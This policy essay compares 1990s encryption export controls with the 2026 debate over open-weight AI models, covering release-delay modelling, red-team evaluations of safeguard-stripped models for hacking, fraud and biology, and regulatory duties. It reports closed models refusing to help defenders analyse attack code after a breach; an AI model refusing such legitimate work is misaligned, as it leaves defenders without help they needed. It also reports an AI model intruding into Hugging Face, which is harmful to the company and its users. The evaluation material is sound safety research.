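The argument is much stronger against restrictions on hosting. An American host keeps records of its customers and must comply with court orders. If the law barred it from offering Kimi K3, a determined customer could rent the model from a foreign host, and American investigators would lose those records. Gomes would prefer to build checks into chips, so that a chip could report or limit large unapproved workloads wherever it was. This might allow people to share weights widely with some supervision, but it would do nothing about the chips already in use. A chip that reports on its owner also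 raises privacy problems, and Clipper failed partly because customers did not want American officials to hold a key to their telephones.

### What a delay is worth

The officials who ran the encryption controls knew they could only delay the spread of strong encryption. Each year of delay let the NSA read messages for another year, without anyone else having to act. Delaying the release of a dangerous AI model, by contrast, helps mainly if people use the time to protect themselves.

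Commey works out when withholding a model is worthwhile by considering three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence agencies; casual attackers, who will use a dangerous model only if it is easy to get; and defenders, such as software maintainers. If a company withholds its model, attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, or wait for a foreign release.

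Each group finds a substitute for the model at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so a group's expected benefit from publication at that date is *q*e<sup>−λt</sup>, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from publication, because it would probably have one anyway.

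The table shows the result after one year, using Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. It assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone and that casual attackers never find a substitute.

| Group | Average wait if the company withholds the model | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Increase from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
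| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

Commey's main result is that withholding weights gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. For example, a foreign spy agency can steal weights, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software generally can't, so publication would help the volunteer more than the agency.

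That doesn't settle the matter, because the last row shows that publication helps casual attackers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of them there are, how much damage they can do, and how much better the defenders become. Commey also counts the harm of being unable to take the weights back. Sophisticated attackers could also gain more than defenders. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at only 0.2, publication would add almost four times as much to those attackers' chances as to the defenders'.

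One compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the model is public. Commey's baseline assumes that selected defenders need a little under five months on average. Applying Commey's formula to that figure and to the attackers' rate of 0.95 gives these chances of success:

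| Time before publication | Chance that the defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 12 months | 70% |

The first months of a delay help the most, and even an unlimited delay would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers might find a substitute before defenders are ready. A delay helps little when defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time.

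Commey chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from evidence. Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, withholding in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably with the range of assumptions. With a wider range, withholding came out best almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

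A more serious limitation is that the model assumes each group searches for a substitute independently. In 2026 the most important substitute was the next Chinese open model, which becomes available to spies, criminals and volunteers on the same day. A spy agency with its own data center can still put a model like Kimi K3 to use sooner than a volunteer. But when everyone is waiting for the same release, the most important factors are how many months away it is and how well defenders use that time.

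In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations instead of releasing it to the public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In September, about five months later, they judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable strengths.

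Five months was enough to find a great many flaws, but the count doesn't show how many had been fixed or how many computers had installed the fixes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that restricted access works. Commey argues more generally that without records of what defenders repaired, a head start looks the same as a privilege for favored customers.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was already too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. It used the same phrase about the genie and the bottle that annoyed the House Intelligence Committee in 1999. The claim was premature, since the best open model was still slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. Uren was right that the abilities would spread, but defenders who had given up in June would have wasted several useful months.

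Restrictions can also slow defenders down. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the closed models they tried refused to process real attack code. They finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to Commey. A closed-model company could solve this particular problem by giving trusted investigators an emergency exemption, if it could verify their identities quickly enough.

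### Companies on both sides

Commercial pressure did much to end the encryption controls, and the 2026 campaign for open weights looks similar at first. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 others, argues that open models let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

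Customers had just seen the risk of such dependence in June, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. A business that had built its work around Fable 5 could only wait, while one that ran an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected. The government had the same concern about its own systems. Commey reports that a national-security memorandum that month told agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling systems they relied on for their missions. The order was meant to protect American security, but it also gave American customers a good reason to consider Chinese models.

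The companies behind the letter have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when more people run models. A cloud company can make money by hosting open models as well as closed ones. These interests help explain why the signatories care so much, but they don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and the argument about depending on one supplier is a good one.

The technology industry was more united in the 1990s. Microsoft, IBM and Netscape competed fiercely, but they all wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad, and none gained much from a rule that weakened everyone's exports. Even the banks supported them. A member of Congress could therefore back the SAFE Act without siding with one group of American technology companies against another.

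In 2026 some of the most successful AI companies make their money by selling access to closed models, and a free model that is three months behind limits what they can charge. A restriction on open weights would remove some of that competition, though this doesn't show that the companies want one. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and the company's warnings about dangerous models could be both sincere and profitable. But an official who wants to restrict open weights can now cite a leading American company on the risks, which officials defending encryption controls in 1999 could not easily do.

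Several companies have interests on both sides of the debate over open weights. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models, then released two open-weight models in 2025. Amazon invests in Anthropic and makes the best American open-weight model. Meta signed the letter while selling a closed model and planning to release the weights of its successor.

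The two campaigns also differ in what they ask of Washington. Software companies in the 1990s wanted permission to sell their products to foreigners. Many supporters of open weights want Americans to remain free to use and host models made in China, some of which compete with American ones. "Buy American" was an argument for lifting the encryption controls, but in 2026 either side can use it. Hedlin uses it to argue that the government should make safer American open models a national priority, and a closed-model company could just as easily use it to argue for keeping Chinese models out.

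## How the harms of encryption and capable AI differ

Even if governments could delay the spread of open models by a few months, the delay would be worth its drawbacks only if the models could do serious harm. The history of encryption is a poor guide to whether they could, because encryption and AI models help wrongdoers in different ways.

| | Strong encryption | Capable open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
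| What a misuser gains | Concealment | Help in planning or carrying out an act |
| Whom wide use protects | Everyone who uses it, automatically | People whose defenders put the model to work in time |
| How harm grows as the technology improves | It levels off once nobody can break the cipher | It can keep growing with the model's abilities |
| Whether anyone can correct a mistake after release | Copies remain, but users want the repaired version | Copies remain, and misusers have no reason to replace them |
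| How narrow the function is | A few closely related tasks | Thousands of tasks, most of them harmless |

Ramzi Yousef's encrypted files hid a plan to blow up airliners, but the encryption didn't help anyone carry it out. Ransomware is a partial exception, because gangs use encryption itself as the weapon, locking a victim's files and selling back the key. But they first have to break into the computer, which an AI model might help them do and encryption doesn't.

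Better ciphers also stopped making much difference long ago. A 256-bit key hides a message no better in practice than a 128-bit key. Encryption blocked more wiretaps after 2015 because more people were using it, not because the ciphers had improved. A better AI model, by contrast, can do things its predecessor couldn't, and nobody knows how capable models will become.

Nobody can withdraw encryption software or model weights once they are published. But when researchers find a flaw in an encryption program, its users have good reason to install the fix because the flaw endangers them, whereas someone who uses a model to attack other people gains nothing from switching to a safer version.

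AI models have a wider range of uses than encryption, which supports arguments both for and against restricting them. Officials in the 1990s could list most of what a criminal might do with encryption, while people testing a general-purpose model may miss a danger because they didn't think to look for it. But banning the model would also prevent thousands of harmless uses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

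A developer deciding whether to publish a model usually wants to know its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond that of existing tools. OpenAI tried to measure this in 2025 for its open-weight model, gpt-oss.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers deliberately made dangerous versions of the model, one for biology and one for hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. People can remove the safeguards in published models, so the researchers tested versions that no longer refused dangerous requests.

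They compared the biology version with three Chinese open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

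The extra training hardly improved the hacking version. None of the models, including o3, got through any of five simulated networks without hints. The hacking version often gave up too early or wasted time on slow commands, and more practice at hacking didn't fix these problems. The researchers estimated that it would solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

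According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the High level, and OpenAI published the weights. The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model special training but tested the rival open models without it. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that a determined attacker might get more capability out of the model.

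In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its release by a shifting internal standard, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, though the company did publish enough for outsiders to challenge its assessment.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged the open model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. A finding that an open model is no more dangerous than o3 is therefore weak evidence that the open models of late 2026 are safe.

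### Hacking and fraud in 2026

The change is clearest in hacking. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

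Kimi K3 did worse at turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on the company's test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. These results are already dated, since stronger open models such as GLM-5.3 have come out.

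All these tests measure what a model can do, not how many attacks people carry out with it. A more capable model might lead to few extra crimes if criminals already have methods that work.

Research on fraud gives some support to that view. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at AISI asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each conversation followed a crime from planning to avoiding detection, and the study included 20,088 tests.

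| | All models | Two open models with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with material ready to use in a crime | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Answers with detailed, hard-to-find guidance | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Removing the safeguards made the models much more likely to produce usable material, but gave users only slightly more hard-to-find information. A fraudster would therefore mainly save work, which could still matter to someone who wants to deceive thousands of people. The tests covered only text, not cloned voices or fake videos. Another AI model graded the answers after the researchers had checked its grades against experts' grades.

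### Biology in the laboratory

Misuse of AI in biology could do the most damage, but the best evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy. About half the people could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet.

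Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. Growing cells succeeded for 69% of people with AI and 55% of those without it, and more people with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

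So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a very large one looks unlikely. Many of the difficulties were in handling equipment and choosing the right materials, which a chatbot can describe but not do. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have those skills.

Its models were also closed and are now more than a year old. Open models have since passed them in general ability, so the result is a reasonable guide to what an open model might have added in early 2026, but it can't show what the best models of December 2026 would add.

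Many warnings about biology rest on weaker evidence. MacCarthy cites a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told an open Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but the test didn't show that the answer was correct or that a novice could have used it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a similar limit. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI didn't grade the answers for accuracy.

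### What defenders do with open models

The best-documented defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 breach, in which GLM-5.2 analyzed the intruder's recorded actions after closed models had refused. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring system detected the breach, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. Some accounts overstated the model's role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect and respond to the breach, and Fortune (2026) also credited the model with detecting it.

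That analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the passwords and other secrets in the records never left the company. The company did not name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The attacker was a closed model. Commey reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. The case shows that access mattered. It does not show that the open model was better, because nobody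 has compared GLM-5.2's work with that of a closed model whose maker had permitted the analysis.

There is less evidence that open models find many software flaws. The largest count so far came from organizations using Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview. But more people can use an open model, including a volunteer who maintains a small program and isn't on a company's list of trusted partners. An open model may also be cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

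Open weights also protect users if a supplier or a government decides to switch a model off, the problem Fable 5's customers faced in June. But a hospital that runs its own copy has to secure it itself and replace it when a better model appears.

Outsiders can examine an open model without asking its maker. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. Researchers who study how models work internally also often need the weights. Cryptographers have long relied on the same kind of outside review.

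### Whether defenders gain more

Supporters of open weights often argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. This was largely true of encryption, because encryption is itself a defense. A browser that encrypts a shopper's card number protects it immediately, and a criminal's use of the same cipher does not weaken that protection.

An AI model protects people only if someone puts it to good use. Using a model to analyze a breach mostly helps the defender. Using one to search software for flaws gives attackers and defenders the same list, so the result depends on who acts first. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. That last step can take years, and some website owners left weak encryption methods switched on for 15. But defenders can search a program for flaws before they release it.

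Better organization would help defenders. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can repair them. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for repair times, which are needed to tell whether defenders are winning.

Defenders are slowest in biology. A model may help researchers design a vaccine, but they still have to test and manufacture it. Dario Amodei's worry about this delay is reasonable, although the laboratory trial suggests that attackers face slow practical work too. Some defenses don't depend on controlling models. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a dangerous order whether the buyer had used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

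### How the answer changes as the gap narrows

Marginal risk depends on when a model is released, as well as on the model itself. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with access to it repair 100 a month. Some months later, another company publishes an open model that can find the same flaws. Attackers could find a tenth of the remaining flaws with existing tools, and all of them with the open model.

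| Open model's delay | Flaws still unrepaired | Attackers could find anyway | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 4 months | 600 | 60 | 540 |

The model is the same in every row. With a delay of ten months, the longest that AISI measured in 2025, publishing the model adds no danger from these flaws. With a delay of four months, the shortest in AISI's 2026 results, publishing it gives attackers 540 more flaws. Publication would also help defenders who had no access to the closed model. If it doubled the speed of repairs, the last 600 flaws would take three months to fix instead of six, but attackers would have the list during those three months.

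If a rival has already published an equally good model, attackers can find all 600 flaws anyway, and a second release doesn't help them find more. Software companies made a similar argument in the 1990s about the foreign availability of encryption.

The argument that a release adds little to what is already available is riskier for AI than for encryption. Once strong ciphers were available everywhere, another one made little difference. But if each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, while the total danger keeps rising. If each release scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, twenty releases add 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

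Developers also choose different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some compare their models with human performance and others with competitors' models. A company can make most releases look safe by choosing its own baseline.

### Duties short of a ban

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. MacCarthy would also ban any model, open or closed, that failed its safety assessment.

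Critics reply that such duties cannot bind the anonymous people who download a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) favor duties in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. But they acknowledge that a developer can't trace misuse of published weights to a particular person or make anyone install an update. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. License terms don't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's license forbade this.

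The objection is strong against duties that apply after release, but much weaker against those that apply before. A developer can test a worst-case version of its model, as OpenAI did, and decide not to release the model. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can get less of it from the model even without safeguards. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures. AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford jointly found that filtering the data was more than ten times as effective against later tampering as adding safeguards after training.

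Removing only some of the training data on a subject may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that cut. Filtering is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because a model can write useful software without knowing how to grow a virus, but not without knowing how programs work.

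MacCarthy would enforce a ban on models that fail by targeting the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. MacCarthy compares this with gun control and with the law against child sexual abuse images. The second comparison is better because those images, like weights and unlike guns, are files that anyone can copy in minutes. Governments can't remove every copy, but they can keep the images off ordinary websites. A similar law on dangerous models would mostly stop casual misusers, who would otherwise find versions without safeguards on the same sites as other models. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

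MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers outside American jurisdiction are the harder problem, and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as an incentive. There is some common ground with Chinese developers. In Tse and colleagues' framework, Z.ai endorsed stricter risk limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add controls to an open model after releasing it. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing its models.

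The framework covers only models near the frontier, which would spare most developers the burden. A university, for example, could still publish a small translation model without expensive tests. But the threshold would rise with every new leading model, so an open model that falls a year behind could drop out of the framework while remaining just as able to attack a company's network. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would be a better way to decide which models to cover.
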